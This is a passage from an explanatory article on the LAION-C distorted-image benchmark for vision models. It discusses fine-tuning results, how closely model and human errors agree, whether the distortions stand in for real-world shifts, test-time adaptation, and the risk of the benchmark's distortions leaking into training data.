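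All the web-trained vision models in the main results, including the LAION-trained one, had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on the four older sets, so zero-shot models might score higher on LAION-C than these models did.

### Training on the distortions

Low scores would be uninformative if the distortions had made the images impossible to recognise. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H/14 on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs altered with the same six distortions.

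| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The pictures contain enough information for a model to classify most of them. On vertical lines at the highest strength, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The figures for shapes and stickers are less certain, because the paper's breakdown by strength gives starting averages of about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers, instead of 64% and 25%.

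Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on cues that people don't use, so its scores are not a target for ordinary models. The scores do show how much a model could gain if its developers trained it on these distortions.

### Whether people and models make the same errors

A model can match human accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured how consistently models and people fail on the same pictures using Cohen's kappa, as Geirhos and colleagues had for sketches. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this measure, called error consistency. Kappa between models and people ranged from roughly 0 to 0.45, about the same as in earlier work with older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

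GPT-4o's explanations of its answers contain some clear examples of dissimilar errors. It labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because some of the small pictures that made up the mosaic showed butterflies.

Li and colleagues collected only one human answer per picture, which weakens their conclusion. They could not measure how often two people fail on the same LAION-C pictures, so it is unclear how low a kappa of 0.3 is.

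The other problem is that kappa can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. On geometric shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and the larger EVA model 81.0%. Even if the model solved every picture that people solved, the two would agree on at most 53.3% of pictures, while chance alone would give 40.3%. The highest possible kappa is therefore

(0.533 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) ≈ 0.22

so a low value there may reflect the model's higher accuracy and not a different way of seeing.

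Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that the LAION-C results lack confidence intervals. Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel worked on both papers. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide, and the team recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier. When they recalculated the earlier results of Geirhos and colleagues, the gap between people and models held up, but many differences between models did not. The finding that models and people make different errors is therefore more reliable than any ranking of models by how closely their errors match people's.

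### Artificial distortions and ordinary photographs

Recognising a boat under 1,200 stickers has no practical use in itself. Li and colleagues treat LAION-C as a stand-in for the unexpected images a model may be given. This works only if models that do well on the distortions also do well on real unfamiliar images.

There is some evidence that scores on ordinary synthetic corruptions track performance under real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) covers models that label every pixel of a street scene. Their average scores on pictures with added noise, blur and weather effects closely tracked their scores on photographs taken in real adverse conditions. This result may not carry over to LAION-C because its distortions, unlike added fog, are meant to look like nothing in the world. A high LAION-C score is also no substitute for testing on ObjectNet,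 which covers real changes of position and viewpoint.

Scores on 16 broad classes also can't be compared directly with scores on sets of 200 or 1,000 classes.

Later tests confirm that the distortions are difficult. Yang and colleagues measured 16.2% accuracy for their ViT-B/16 at the middle strength. Li and colleagues' similar ViT-B/16 averaged 47.1% over all strengths. The difference is probably due mainly to the number of classes, since Yang and colleagues appear to have kept all 1,000.

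They also tried several test-time adaptation methods. Tent, which adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but lowered it on LAION-C from 16.2% to 0.8%. A model that starts out mostly wrong can become more confident in its errors. Their own method, which pulls the embeddings of test images back towards those of ordinary photographs, reached 26.3% on LAION-C.

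*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether newer chat models can name the distortion in an image instead of the object. The best of 18 models scored 61.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, and a majority vote of people scored 65.7%. The human test used only 233 pictures, so the difference between people and the best model could be due to chance.

LAION-C's distortions may stop being new to models, as ImageNet-C's did. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but their code is public and works on any photograph. Yang and colleagues have already applied the distortions to six other image collections. A search for copied test images, like those run on LAION-400M, would not find training images made by distorting other photographs.
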